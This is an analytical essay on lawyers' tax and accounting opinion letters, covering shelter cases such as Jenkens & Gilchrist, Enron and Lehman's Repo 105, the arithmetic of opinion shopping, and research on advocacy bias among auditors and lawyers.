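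In an amendment to Circular 230 that took effect in June 2005, the Treasury set detailed requirements for lawyers who wrote "covered opinions". These included written advice on listed transactions and many other letters that a client might use to defend against penalties. The lawyer had to identify the relevant facts, avoid unreasonable assumptions and relate the law to those facts. Accounting Today's *The LTCH court decision* explained that it was not enough to say a deal could be profitable without a factual basis for the claim. A limited opinion had to include a warning that it gave no protection on issues it left out.

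Lawyers could avoid many of these requirements with the disclaimer that Rothman describes, and they added it even to e-mails that had nothing to do with shelters. The Treasury repealed the covered-opinion rules in June 2014, explaining that they were burdensome, hard to apply and of little benefit, and that they had encouraged misleading disclaimers. It replaced their drafting checklist with the general standard now in force, which covers all written tax advice, keeps the ban on unreasonable assumptions and requires reasonable efforts to find the facts.

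Congress made its strictest change in March 2010, when it wrote the economic substance test into the tax code. If a taxpayer relies on a possible profit to pass the test, that profit must be substantial compared with the tax saving, after counting fees as costs. Daugerdas had argued that the law left open whether to count fees, but the code now requires it for transactions after March 2010.

A taxpayer whose deal fails the test owes a penalty of 20% of the unpaid tax, or 40% if they did not disclose the relevant facts. Reasonable cause is no defence, so even a careful letter from an independent lawyer gives no protection. Supporters could argue that taxpayers therefore have no reason to buy permissive opinions. The drawback is that taxpayers who take honest advice about a borderline deal can still be penalised.

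In 2013, the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Woods* that the penalty for inflated values could apply even when the whole transaction was a sham. Some appeals courts, including the one that decided *Klamath*, had refused to apply it in such cases. *Woods* involved the COBRA shelter, which Ernst & Young sold with Jenkens's help.

### Whether the market shrank

The mass trade in paired-option losses did not return on its old scale after Jenkens closed. Most of the IRS's listed transactions date from before 2009, and the agency added few in the following decade. That could mean there were fewer shelters or that the IRS was slower to detect them, since the list includes only transactions it chose to name.

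One of the late additions was the syndicated conservation easement, a large new trade in which a promoter forms a partnership that owns land and sells shares in the partnership to investors. The partnership then gives up the right to develop the land, usually to a land trust, and deducts the value of that right as a charitable gift. An investor who pays $100,000 and receives a $400,000 deduction saves $148,000 at a 37% tax rate, for a gain of $48,000. The deduction depends on an appraiser's claim that the land could have been worth several times what the partnership recently paid for it. The IRS listed deals that promised deductions of at least two and a half times the investment in Notice 2017-10.

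Since 2006, a taxpayer who grossly overvalues a charitable gift has had no reasonable-cause defence, so penalty protection can't explain why investors bought the worst of these deals. The paperwork may still have reassured them, as Rothman suggested it did for some taxpayers, or they may have expected no audit. These deals also show how a permissive opinion can survive a change in the rules, because a lawyer can write correctly about the requirements for an easement while an appraiser supplies the false valuation.

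In September 2023 a federal jury in Atlanta convicted two sellers of easement shelters, the accountant Jack Fisher and the lawyer James Sinnott. Their shelters had produced more than $1.3 billion in deductions. In January 2024 a judge sentenced them to 25 and 23 years in prison, longer than the 15 years Daugerdas received. As in his case, the evidence included backdated documents, and backdating is easier to prove than bad faith about the law. In December 2022 Congress had also begun to deny most partnership easement deductions above two and a half times the partners' investment, a limit that can be applied without judging an opinion letter.

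Small captive insurers were the other main growth area. A business owner sets up an insurance company that his family owns, and his business deducts the premiums it pays to that company. Under section 831(b) of the tax code, an eligible small insurer pays no tax on the premiums. If a business at a 35% rate pays $1.2 million a year, it saves $420,000 in tax while the money stays in the family. The arrangement is lawful when the insurer covers real risks at a fair price. Whether it does depends on the policies, claims and pricing, so a legal opinion that assumes these are sound leaves out the main issue.

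The IRS ran into procedural problems in its campaign against easement deals and captive insurance arrangements. In 2022 the Tax Court held the IRS's easement notice invalid because the agency had not first asked for public comment. The Treasury issued regulations listing the easement deals in October 2024 and certain captive arrangements in January 2025.

### The rules since 2024

In December 2024 the Treasury proposed further changes to Circular 230 that would remove provisions on return preparers and some contingent fees, which courts had made unenforceable, and add standards for appraisers. The appraiser standards were relevant to the easement trade, where the appraisal mattered more than the legal opinion.

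Meanwhile, courts were deciding how far the no-excuse penalty reaches. The 2010 act applies only where the economic substance test is "relevant", but does not define the word. In *Liberty Global*, a 2023 case about a company's internal restructuring, a federal court in Colorado refused to treat relevance as a separate question. In November 2025 the Tax Court disagreed in *Patel*, a case about captive insurance. It held that a judge must decide relevance separately, then found that the test was relevant and that the arrangement lacked economic substance. The disagreement affects advisers because a broader test exposes more ordinary tax planning to a penalty that no advice can excuse.

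Courts were still ruling on old shelters. Lucero (February 2026) reported in *Tax Court Rejects Son-of-Boss Promoter's Penalty Dispute* that a promoter could not contest certain penalties for failing to report his deals because he had not taken part in the IRS's appeals process.

The likelihood of an audit may matter more than any of these rules. The Treasury's inspector general for tax administration found that the IRS lost about a quarter of its staff between January and May 2025. The agency still receives information under the disclosure rules, but it needs auditors to read the forms and lawyers to try the cases.

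## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Congress and the Treasury aimed their new rules mainly at advisers with a stake in the deal and at convenient assumptions. Letters also favoured the client for reasons those rules do not cover.

Lehman Brothers is one example. In its Repo 105 trades, the bank handed over securities worth at least 105% of the cash it received, promised to buy them back within days, and reported the transfers as sales. It had about $50 billion of these trades open at the end of May 2008, and it relied on an opinion letter from Linklaters. The table compares that letter with the ones for Jenkens & Gilchrist's clients, Enron and Maple Bank.

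| | Jenkens & Gilchrist | Enron | Lehman Brothers | German dividend trades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who asked | The firm's own shelter clients | Enron, for its auditor | Lehman's London arm | Maple Bank |
| Question put | Would the tax loss stand? | Was the asset sold, or only: did a new company issue an interest in it? | Is a repo a sale in English law? | Can the bank claim the dividend tax? |
| Facts assumed | The buyer had business reasons | The deal had a business purpose | The contract recorded the real agreement | Buyer and short seller had not coordinated |
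| Writer's pay | 3% to 6% of the loss | Large fees from a regular client | Not known | Not known |
| Who declined or objected | An Ernst & Young adviser and a junior lawyer | Sherron Watkins, after the deals | American law firms | Nobody on record |
| What was wrong | The law and the facts | Often too narrow a question, sometimes a missing fact | Perhaps only the narrow question | The facts |

### Four ways to a favourable letter

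A client can get a favourable letter by choosing the writer, choosing the question, supplying the facts or paying for the answer. Most of the cases combine several of these.

Lehman is the clearest case of a client choosing who wrote its opinion. ABA Journal's *Lehman Used Linklaters Opinion to Justify Aggressive Accounting, Report Says* recounts that the bank could not find an American law firm that would classify the trades as true sales, so it relied on a letter that Linklaters had meant for the bank's European business. The American firms and Linklaters were applying different countries' laws, and each may have been right about its own. The article mentions no suggestion that Linklaters departed from British law. Lehman was therefore choosing a legal system as much as a lawyer. Most Jenkens & Gilchrist clients, by contrast, did not choose who wrote their opinions, because the lawyers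 who sold the shelter also signed the letter.

Choosing the question mattered most at Enron, where Vinson & Elkins wrote true-issuance opinions for some deals in place of true-sale opinions.

Lehman's letter was narrow in a similar way. Linklaters' *Repurchase Transactions under a Global Master Repurchase Agreement* (2006) addresses whether an English court would treat the transfer as a sale or as a charge, which is a lender's claim over an asset that the borrower still partly owns. Linklaters examined only the standard repo contract. Under that contract, the buyer could do as it liked with the securities and had to return securities of the same kind, but not the same ones. Linklaters concluded that the seller kept no ownership and had therefore made a sale. Lehman's promise to buy securities back made the trade a loan in economic terms, but it did not change that conclusion. The same reasoning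 would cover an ordinary repo under the contract, and Lehman reported its ordinary repos as loans.

Jenkens and Freshfields addressed the main question in their letters, whether the tax authority had to allow the claim, and did not need a narrower one.

Freshfields is the clearest case of lawyers supplying the facts, because the judges upheld Johannemann's conviction on the basis of his false assumptions, not his reading of the law. The Jenkens letters also depended on convenient facts, in their case about the buyers' reasons for investing. No one has shown that Linklaters' letter for Lehman depended on such facts. It warned that a court would look behind the contract if it was a sham, for example if the parties secretly intended that the buyer would never return any securities. That example did not describe Lehman's trades, in which the buyers did return securities.

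Jenkens, which charged a percentage fee, is the clearest case of a firm being paid for its answer. No comparable evidence has come out about Linklaters. Vinson & Elkins falls between the two. Its pay did not depend on any one letter, but it had reason to keep so large a client happy.

The American rules described in the previous section deal fairly directly with two of the four methods, the writer's pay and the supply of facts. None of the rules limits how many firms a client may ask.

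### The arithmetic of asking around

Suppose a client's plan has a 35% chance of surviving in court. Lawyers who study it honestly reach estimates that average 35%, with a standard deviation of 10 points. If the estimates follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of them lie between 25% and 45%.

A lawyer will sign a "more likely than not" letter only if her own estimate is above 50%, which is 15 points, or 1.5 standard deviations, above the average. If the estimates follow a bell curve, 6.7% are that high, so about one firm in 15 will sign. A client who asks ten independent firms therefore has a 50% chance (1 − 0.933¹⁰) of getting at least one letter.

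| Firms asked | "More likely than not", standard deviation of 10 points | "More likely than not", standard deviation of 15 points | "Should" (60%), standard deviation of 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 16% | 1% |
| 3 | 19% | 40% | 2% |
| 10 | 50% | 82% | 6% |
| 30 | 87% | 99% | 17% |

If the client asks 30 firms, the chance that at least one says yes is 87%, but the plan's real chance of success is still 35%. The firm that signs has made an honest mistake, which became likely because the client asked so many firms.

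The table also helps explain why an auditor might insist on a "should" opinion, as Andersen did for Enron's tax deals. An opinion is much less likely to meet this higher threshold by luck, but a writer can still reach it by assuming away the difficult point, as PwC did for Chesapeake.

Someone who reads only the finished letter can't tell how many firms the client asked. Suppose half of all plans are weak, with lawyers' estimates of their chance of success averaging 35%, and half are sound, with an average of 65%. If every client asks one firm, 93% of the sound plans and 7% of the weak ones get a letter, so 93% of the plans with letters are sound. If every client is willing to ask up to 30 firms, all the sound plans and 87% of the weak ones get a letter. Only 53% of the plans with letters are then sound, so a letter is almost no evidence that a plan is sound.

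Real lawyers are less independent than this. They read the same cases and attend the same conferences, so they tend to err in the same direction. If their estimates have a correlation of 0.5, the chance that at least one of ten firms says yes falls from 50% to about 30%. Full opinions are also expensive, although a client can spend less by sounding out firms before commissioning one.

The calculation also assumes that no firm knows about the others. A lawyer who put the plan's chances at 52% and then learned that nine competent firms had declined would have good reason to think the mistake was hers.

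Opinion shopping works best for borderline plans. If lawyers put a plan's chance at 10% on average, with the same standard deviation, a client who asks 30 firms has about one chance in a thousand of getting an honest favorable opinion. Mass-market shelters such as those of Jenkens were much closer to the 10% plan once a lawyer looked at the true facts. Their sellers needed more than the luck of finding a lenient lawyer, which fits the evidence that the sellers invented the buyers' motives.

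### Rating agencies and auditors

Economists have studied the same problem in credit ratings. A bond issuer pays an agency such as Moody's or S&P to rate its bonds and can often see a proposed rating before deciding whether to pay for it. After many top-rated mortgage securities failed in 2007 and 2008, researchers asked why ratings had become too generous.

The model in Skreta and Veldkamp (2009) is the closest to the arithmetic above, because every agency in it gives an honest, unbiased forecast. Issuers had been paying for ratings since the 1970s, but the upward bias had appeared only recently, and Skreta and Veldkamp attributed it to assets becoming more complex. Agencies mostly agree on a simple bond, so an issuer gains little by asking several of them. Their forecasts for a complicated security vary more, and the highest can be far too high. The table shows the same effect for opinion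 letters. When the standard deviation rises from 10 to 15 points, the chance that at least one of ten firms says yes rises from 50% to 82%. A shelter made of paired options and a partnership was much harder to judge than an ordinary sale of shares.

*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) also models rating agencies that can lie. An investment is equally likely to be good or bad, and an agency receives an imperfect signal of its quality. The agency proposes a rating, and the issuer pays only if it wants that rating published. Some investors recognize inflated ratings, while others believe them. An agency that rates a bad investment highly earns its fee but loses reputation if the investment defaults.

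In the model, two competing rating agencies serve the market worse than one for many parameter values. A second rating could give investors more information, but it also gives the issuer another chance to get a flattering one. Agencies inflate ratings more in a boom, when more investors are trusting and an agency is less likely to be caught. They also inflate ratings more for issuers who bring them more business, which is the concern about Vinson & Elkins's work for Enron.

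Bolton and colleagues' conclusions about remedies for inflated ratings apply to opinion letters too. If issuers must pay a fee before they know the rating, the agency no longer gains by inflating it. But the issuer can still pay several agencies and publish the best result, so their proposal also requires disclosure of every rating the issuer has requested. Even disclosure would not stop an issuer that already knows which agency is lenient and asks no other.

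The evidence on actual ratings suggests that shopping was only part of the problem. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, found that as competition from a third agency, Fitch, increased, the ratings of the two established agencies went up and became worse at predicting default. Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013), in *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, examined collateralised debt obligations, which are securities built from pools of other debts. Those with top ratings from both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those with a top rating from only one. If issuers had simply been picking the best of several honest ratings, the securities with two top ratings should have been safer. The agencies had also adjusted ratings upward beyond what their own models supported when a competitor's assumptions were more lenient.

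Griffin and colleagues call this catering. Among law firms, it would mean that the average estimate itself moves toward what clients want. If that average rose from 35% to 40% in the example, the chance that at least one of ten firms would say yes would rise from 50% to 82%, with no change in the law or the plan.

Auditors are a closer comparison, because they also sign professional opinions that the client pays for. Early American studies found that companies gained nothing by changing auditors, since the new auditor's first opinion was no more favourable than the old one's last. The accounting researcher Clive Lennox thought the new opinion should instead be compared with the one the old auditor would have given. Suppose a failing company faces a 90% chance of an unfavourable opinion from its old auditor and a 70% chance from a new one. Switching triples its chance of a clean opinion, but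 it will probably still get an unfavourable one, so a before-and-after study would find no gain.

In *Do companies successfully engage in opinion-shopping?*, Lennox (2000) used data on companies that kept their auditors as well as those that switched, and estimated what opinion each would have received if it had done the opposite. The results indicated that British companies did shop successfully. Using the same method in *Opinion Shopping and Audit Committees*, Lennox (2002) estimated that opinion shopping motivated 17% of auditor dismissals in the United States between 1996 and 1998. Those dismissals came later in the reporting period than other dismissals. He suggested that companies might be waiting to see what the old auditor would conclude, or leaving the new one less time to find problems.

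That estimate is striking because American companies must promptly disclose a change of auditor and any recent disagreement with the old one. They don't have to disclose that a law firm declined to write an opinion, so shopping for lawyers should be easier to hide.

Later studies disagree about how harmful opinion shopping is. Accounting Today's *Opinion shopping hurts auditor independence* describes research by Jong-Hag Choi and three colleagues on 3,500 distressed American companies over nine years. Among the companies that went bankrupt, 45% of those that had shopped for an opinion had a clean one, compared with 19% of the others, according to the magazine CFO. *Opinion Shopping through Same-Firm Audit Office Switches* (2019), by contrast, covers companies that avoided a warning about their survival by moving to another office of the same audit firm. Such moves were more common among companies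 at low risk of bankruptcy, and the companies that succeeded in avoiding a warning later reported better-quality earnings. They tended to pick offices that rarely issued false warnings, so some were probably leaving an auditor who was too cautious.

Where a client shops also seems to matter. In Spain, Garcia Osma, Gill-de-Albornoz Noguer and colleagues (2022) found successful opinion shopping between audit firms but not between partners, whereas earlier research in China had found it between partners too.

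A client who asks a second law firm may also have a good reason, since one firm in 15 in the example would wrongly refuse a letter for a sound plan. The problem arises when the client keeps asking until a firm agrees and hides the refusals.

### Reputation as a safeguard

In legal scholarship, a gatekeeper is a professional whose approval a deal needs. Kraakman's *Gatekeepers* (1986) considered when the law should impose liability on people who neither plan misconduct nor are its main beneficiaries, but might be able to prevent it. Twenty years later, after Enron, John Coffee's book *Gatekeepers* examined why auditors, lawyers, securities analysts and rating agencies had failed to stop managers from looting their companies.

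In theory, reputation should deter gatekeepers even if they face no liability. A law firm has many clients, and its signature is valuable only while others trust it, so it should refuse to risk that trust for one client's fee.

By this logic, Jenkens had the most to fear. If the IRS has a 1% chance of correcting any one return, as in Johnson's illustration, a firm that signs 100 letters has a 63% chance that the IRS corrects at least one. The real danger was greater, because an investigator who finds one buyer can ask the seller for the names of the others. Yet Jenkens sold to more than 100 buyers, and its board welcomed the practice.

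Part of the explanation is that the firm and the partner faced different risks. Daugerdas kept most of the fees he brought in, while the damage to Jenkens's reputation hurt hundreds of lawyers who had received little or none of that money. Concern for reputation deters a firm only if the people who would be hurt by its collapse can control the lawyers signing the letters, and Jenkens's leaders could not or did not control the Chicago office.

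A firm's good reputation can also make its permissive letters more valuable. A court or an auditor is likely to take a letter from a respected firm more seriously than one from an unknown lawyer. Most of the firms stayed in business. Jenkens closed, but Sidley, Vinson & Elkins, Linklaters and Freshfields are still operating.

Vinson & Elkins, which had a reputation for caution, is a harder test of the theory. The theory may have worked there in a limited way, because the firm often gave a true-issuance opinion where a true-sale opinion would have been difficult to defend. A firm that cares about its reputation has strong reasons to avoid a false statement, but much weaker reasons to avoid a true statement about the wrong question, which it can defend years later. Reputation may therefore push careful firms toward narrow opinion letters.

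Rostain and Regan (2014), in *Confidence Games*, attribute the American shelter boom to antitax politicians' attacks on the IRS, greater competition among firms, weaker norms against aggressive advice among tax practitioners, and new financial instruments that made shelters harder to detect. A review in Legal Business' *Snake Hall* also cites pressure from profit-per-partner figures.

Several of these causes match the rating models. A weaker IRS makes it less likely that the writer of a bad letter will be penalised, complex instruments leave more room for honest disagreement, and relaxed norms move the average estimate in the client's favour. The two literatures grew out of different scandals, so the overlap makes each account more credible. At Jenkens, though, personal pay and weak supervision seem to explain more than the market does. The book also covers only the American shelter trade,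 and a weakened IRS can't explain letters written in London about repos or in Frankfurt about German dividends.

Rostain and Regan also argue that the firms defrauded their clients as well as the government. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that clients were paying for the conclusion they wanted, but there is evidence for both. Daugerdas had warned his client Coleman not to expect a profit, so Coleman knew roughly what he was buying. The towboat owner David Jump, however, convinced a judge that he had trusted his adviser. The difference matters for deterrence because deceived clients sue, as some of Jenkens's clients did.

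### Refusals and sound opinions

Some people did object, including some at Ernst & Young and Jenkens. At KPMG, superiors overruled an internal objection to BLIPS, according to Accounting Today's *Tax shelters come under Senate's harsh scrutiny*. The American firms that would not support Lehman's accounting are the best evidence for the gatekeeper theory, because they turned down one of Wall Street's largest banks.

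None of these refusals stopped a plan. The insiders could object, but their superiors or the partner in charge decided. The American firms could refuse to give an opinion but could not prevent Lehman from getting one from another firm. A gatekeeper's refusal works only if the client cannot turn to another gatekeeper, or if the next one learns of the refusal.

Refusals are also harder to find than letters. A firm that declines usually leaves no signed document, and professional secrecy discourages it from disclosing the refusal. Investigators learned about the refusals in these cases only because the plans went ahead and failed. Clients who gave up after a refusal do not appear in the record, so the cases probably make lawyers look more compliant than they are.

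Most opinion letters concern deals that nobody ever disputes, which supports the lawyers who defend opinion practice, such as Steven Schwarcz and the practitioners who objected to the penalty in *Canal*. Lennox similarly estimated that about five in six of the auditor dismissals he studied had motives other than opinion shopping.

Permissive opinions can remain readily available even when most lawyers are honest. In the worked example, 14 in 15 firms correctly refuse to sign, but a persistent client still gets a letter. A survey could show that nearly all lawyers give sound advice, even though nearly all the letters that reach auditors and tax authorities for weak plans are wrong.

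Scholars and regulators also disagree about how well lawyers serve as gatekeepers in general. In *Remarks by Commissioner Lee at PLI's Corporate Governance*, Lee (2022), then a commissioner of the Securities and Exchange Commission, listed lapses well beyond Enron, including the backdating of stock options and improper trading in mutual funds. She argued that lawyers' bad advice, especially about disclosure, harms the public and that the existing standards for lawyers were inadequate.

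Kim (2021), in *Do Lawyers Make Good Gatekeepers?*, is more hopeful. She thinks lawyers' work on disclosure may bring investors a net benefit over the longer term. Based on one study, she also suggests that appointing lawyers to company boards may be the best way to use them against misconduct, though she calls for more research. Lennox's American data are a reason for caution about relying on board members. Audit committees were more likely to disapprove of an auditor's dismissal when it looked like opinion shopping, but their independent members were also more likely to leave afterwards.

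## Whether the lawyers believed their own letters

Concern for her reputation restrains a lawyer only if she realizes that her letter puts it at risk. The courts that convicted Paul Daugerdas and Ulf Johannemann found that they knew their letters were wrong. Other lawyers may have come to believe what their clients were paying them to say. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) calls this "moral seduction" and argues that professionals are often unaware of how much a conflict of interest has compromised them.

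Suppose a plan has a 35% chance of being upheld in court. One lawyer reads the authorities, puts the odds at 35%, and signs a "more likely than not" letter because the fee is good. Another starts with the cases that help the client, finds reasons why the rest don't apply, sincerely arrives at 55%, and signs a letter that could be identical to the first.

Whether the lawyers believed their letters affects which remedies would work. A lawyer who knows her letter is wrong can weigh the fee against prison or a lawsuit, so heavier penalties and more audits should influence her, but a lawyer who has persuaded herself that it is right thinks those penalties don't apply to her. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, make this argument about the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which raised the criminal penalties for accounting fraud. Professionals who don't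 notice their bias can't correct it, and a distant, uncertain punishment influences them less than a client they see every week. A lawyer who believes her letter will write a different one only if someone changes how she works, for instance by hiding the client's preferred answer from her or by having someone other than the client choose and pay her.

### Tax advisers who know what the client wants

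A client's wishes can affect an adviser's judgement directly, or indirectly by affecting the adviser's research. *Do effects of client preference on accounting professionals' information search* (Kadous, Magro and Spilker, 2008) describes both effects. Cloyd and Spilker had documented the indirect effect in 1999, finding that tax professionals searching for precedents concentrated on decisions that favoured the client. An adviser who finds all four of the decisions that favour a client, but only three of the six that don't, can weigh them honestly and still conclude that the client will probably win.

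Cloyd, Spilker and Wood (2012), in *The Effects of Supervisory Advice on Tax Professionals' Information Search Behaviors*, gave 83 experienced tax professionals a simulated research task, varying the client's preferred answer and the supervisor's initial view. Participants who showed more confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence for an answer one already favours, rated the support for the client's position more highly, and those who gave higher ratings recommended the position more strongly. The results generally fitted the researchers' predictions when the client had a loss, as shelter buyers did, but not when the client had a gain.

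Supervisors are better at resisting bias toward the client in some experiments. Barrick, Cloyd and Spilker (2004), in *The Influence of Biased Tax Research Memoranda on Supervisors' Initial Judgments*, gave supervisors research memos about a client whose preferred position lacked even a "realistic possibility" of success. An unbiased memo with the correct conclusion persuaded them more than a biased one. In *Mitigating Advocacy Bias*, an experiment with 75 tax professionals, those in the role of reviewer were significantly less likely to lean toward the client than those who prepared the advice. This is a point in favour of the two-partner approval that most firms in Hall and Cummings's survey required.

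A reviewer is less useful if the person in charge has already taken a view. Wilks (2002), in *Predecisional distortion of evidence as a consequence of real-time audit review*, found that auditors who learned a partner's opinion before they read the evidence interpreted each item as more consistent with it. In a tax experiment, Hatfield (2000), in *The effect of accountability on the evaluation of evidence*, found that accountants gave up their own first opinion for their supervisor's only when the supervisor favoured the client. *The Effect of Staff Accountant Objectivity in the Review and Decision Process* found that partners and managers tended to judge how objective a staff report was by whether it confirmed their own initial opinion. Doubts may therefore disappear before anyone writes them down in a firm whose senior partner wants the deal.

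The most important question for penalties is whether danger to the adviser removes the bias. Kadous and colleagues use the term practice risk for an adviser's exposure to the consequences of a bad recommendation. In *The Effects of Exposure to Practice Risk on Tax Professionals' Judgements*, tax professionals recommended an aggressive position more strongly for a low-risk client than for a high-risk client with an identical transaction. Advisers can evidently restrain themselves when a mistake would hurt them, so penalties can help. But their reading of the same law varied with the danger to themselves, so it was not disinterested.

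Research on tax advisers more broadly is less uniform than these results suggest. *The Role Of Client Advocacy In The Development Of Tax Professionals' Advice* describes earlier findings on the advocate's role as mixed. A dissertation, *The effect of source credibility on tax professional judgment in consulting engagements*, had tax professionals review memos for different kinds of work. They reviewed a memo most thoroughly when it came from the firm's national tax office and the firm had proposed the idea to the client, a kind of work they saw as prone to bias. The dissertation concludes that strong incentives do not necessarily impair objectivity.

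More recent work has found that tax professionals are also biased towards clients they sympathise with. In Portland State University's *The Sympathy Factor*, Mary Marshall and two co-authors tested this by giving professionals a transaction in which the client needed a favourable result either to help someone else or for a selfish reason.

### Students and lawyers given a side

Practising lawyers tend to overrate their own cases, but they also choose their clients and fields, so those who defend a position may have believed in it from the start. Experimenters avoid this problem by assigning sides at random.

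Eigen and Listokin (2012, *Do Lawyers Really Believe Their Own Hype, and Should They?*) surveyed students at four American law schools after moot court competitions, in which students argue an invented appeal. The students overwhelmingly thought that the law favoured the side they had been randomly assigned. Their legal writing instructors rated the more overconfident students as worse advocates, so persuading themselves did not seem to help students argue their case.

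Those students had typically spent more than 30 hours on the case. Spamann (2020), in *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, found a similar bias after 40 minutes. In company-law classes at two leading American law schools, 391 students argued an insider-trading case in groups of three, with one student speaking for the government, one for the defendant, and one acting as a judge. Afterwards each student anonymously predicted who would win in the Supreme Court.

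| Role drawn | Share predicting a government win |
|---|---|
| Government's lawyer | 50% |
| Judge | 40% |
| Defendant's lawyer | 20% |

The gap between the two sets of lawyers appeared in all six semesters. It was no larger for students who had known their side for five days than for those who learned it in class. It measures how many students changed their prediction, not by how much, and Spamann notes that it is consistent with 70% of them having no bias.

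In the last two semesters, half the students also read a reminder that they had been advocates and should now answer as "a neutral, sober observer". The gap was 26 points among those who read it and 31 points among other students who learned their side in class. The difference is well within the margin of error, but the sample was too small to rule out a useful effect. Lawyers who tell themselves to be objective are probably giving themselves a similar reminder.

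Other interventions have worked, though not yet with lawyers on legal questions. Spamann cites Babcock and colleagues, who in 1997 eliminated the bias in a mock lawsuit by asking participants to write down the weaknesses of their own case before they negotiated. In 2019, Hippel and Hoeppner replicated the bias found in the earlier experiments behind that work. A long-form opinion also lists the arguments against the client, but writing them down may reduce the bias less if the lawyer has already reached her conclusion.

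Melnikoff and Strohminger (2020), in *The automatic influence of advocacy on lawyers and novices*, went further and tested whether people need to argue a case before it affects them. They ran ten experiments with 3,104 participants. In one, participants read about Harrison, a finance chief on trial for embezzling $1.5 million. Some learned that he was innocent and others that he was guilty. Each then drew the role of defence or prosecuting lawyer in a game that paid the best players a $10 bonus.

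The participants also judged which of ten unrelated acts, five good and five bad, reflected Harrison's true self. The defenders picked an average of 3.7 good acts and 1.9 bad ones, while the prosecutors picked 2.4 good and 3.4 bad.

In two of the experiments, participants imagined that one side had retained them in a trade secrets dispute between a chemical company and a former employee. In one, they wrote about what would be fulfilling in the job and then gave their views on the employee's guilt and the damages, without arguing for either side. In the other, participants who correctly guessed whether he had stolen the secrets entered a draw for $200. Melnikoff and Strohminger report that the bias toward their own side appeared among professional lawyers as well as novices, and also when people stood to gain from being right.

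In Engel and Glöckner's *Role-Induced Bias in Court* (2013), participants played defence counsel or prosecutor and then predicted the court's ruling. Their predictions still leaned toward their own side after they had left the role, even though they could expect a substantial reward for accuracy.

### Auditors, disclosure and pay for accuracy

Auditors are meant to be neutral, but the companies they audit hire, pay and sometimes fire them, as MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence* points out. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman gave five accounting problems to 139 auditors at one of the Big Four firms, all of whom had recently come from Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor. Half imagined that the company had hired them as its auditor, and the other half imagined that an outside investor had hired them. Each problem included the company's own accounting, which the researchers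 had designed to push the limits of the rules.

The auditors working for the company approved its accounting 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those working for the investor. When the auditors made their own valuations, the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. The effect is modest, but the auditors had read only one sentence about who hired them, and the consent form they signed was titled "Auditor independence and bias".

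A small bias matters more when a client can ask several professionals. If each auditor decides independently, a company that asks three of them has a 51% chance of at least one approval when the approval rate is 21%, and a 64% chance when it is 29%.

In a second experiment, 112 members of the public played buyers, sellers and their agents in the sale of a company that a panel of experts valued at $14 million. After advising their clients, the agents gave the researchers a private valuation, and could earn $3 if it came close to the experts' figure. Sellers' agents valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and buyers' agents valued it at $9.8 million.

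The agents knew that their role had influenced them but badly underestimated how much. Buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their valuation by about $130,000, but their average valuation was $4.2 million below the experts'. In a third experiment, 57% of the agents bet that their private valuation was within $1.5 million of the experts' figure, and only 25% were right.

The agents' private valuations did not differ significantly whether they received a flat $9, a share of the gain, or the hope of future business. This counts against the idea that hourly billing would prevent permissive letters, but it is weak evidence about a partner who keeps 70% of the fee, because the experiment involved tiny sums. The type of pay did affect what the agents told their clients. Those hoping for future business were the least likely to endorse the client's valuation unchanged, and two-thirds of the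 changes they suggested made it more extreme.

Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore found that disclosing a conflict of interest might increase bias, partly because advisers feel morally licensed to exaggerate once they have disclosed it, according to the abstract on Decision Science News. If so, Congress was right to go beyond disclosure in 2004, when it barred taxpayers from using certain letters by conflicted advisers as a defence against penalties.

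In *Reports of solving the conflicts of interest in auditing are highly exaggerated* (2006), Bazerman, Moore and colleagues answered a critic, Nelson, who wanted more data before any reform of auditing. They argued that doing nothing was the greater risk and that the industry had used arguments like his to defend a profitable system. Their remedy, removing auditors' ties to their clients, would be much harder to apply to lawyers, whose job is to serve their clients.

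### From an experiment to a signed letter

Among other differences from a senior partner signing an opinion letter, these participants did not risk punishment for fraud, which Moore and colleagues consider perhaps the most serious limit of their work. This matters less for the shelter years than it might seem, because on Johnson's illustrative odds the IRS would have corrected about one shelter return in a hundred. A partner who thought about the danger at all could reasonably have thought it small.

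Experience seems to reduce the bias without removing it. In *Effects of Experience, Task Specific Information, and Risk on Tax Professionals' Judgments*, tax seniors, who are fairly junior despite the title, judged income less likely to be taxable than managers and partners did when the facts were neutral or against the client. But Moore and colleagues found no effect of age or years of practice among auditors who averaged five years in the job, and Melnikoff and Strohminger found the bias in professional lawyers.

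Evidence from outside the laboratory is consistent with this. UVA Health's *Bias in the courtroom* describes a real-world experiment in which forensic psychologists and psychiatrists assessed sexually violent offenders. Those who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to rate the risk of reoffending higher than those who thought they were working for the defence. The experts were qualified professionals with an ethical duty to be impartial, so they are probably the closest match to a lawyer writing an opinion.

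The experiments therefore make it plausible that some partners sincerely rated a 35% position above 50%, especially where the law was unsettled, but they don't show how many did. Partners who wrote shelter letters for years had also chosen that work, and firms had hired them to do it, which random assignment leaves out.

### Where the files point to knowledge

Self-persuasion works best on open questions. The researchers had told Harrison's defenders and prosecutors whether he had stolen the money, and what changed was their view of his character. Nobody in these experiments came to believe that a client had told them something he had not. Bias in weighing evidence does not explain why Jenkens & Gilchrist's letters attributed business motives to clients who had never claimed any, or why Johannemann assumed that the two sides had not coordinated trades when he knew that they had.

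Hiding the facts behind a letter is further evidence that the lawyer did not believe it, since a lawyer who did would have little reason to hide them. Daugerdas refused to let clients sign the statements about their own motives, and Johannemann removed the short sales from his revised opinions. Concealment is not conclusive, because a lawyer may believe an argument and still expect a hostile tax office to reject it, but a lawyer who thinks her argument would survive full disclosure can test it by disclosing.

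Among those convicted, the German tax lawyer Hanno Berger is the most likely to have sincerely believed his own legal claims. He reportedly never stopped insisting that his trades were lawful, whereas a lawyer who didn't believe this would have had good reason to cooperate, as Berger's former partner did. But Berger may simply have misjudged his chances, and sincerity about the law would not excuse false statements about the trades.

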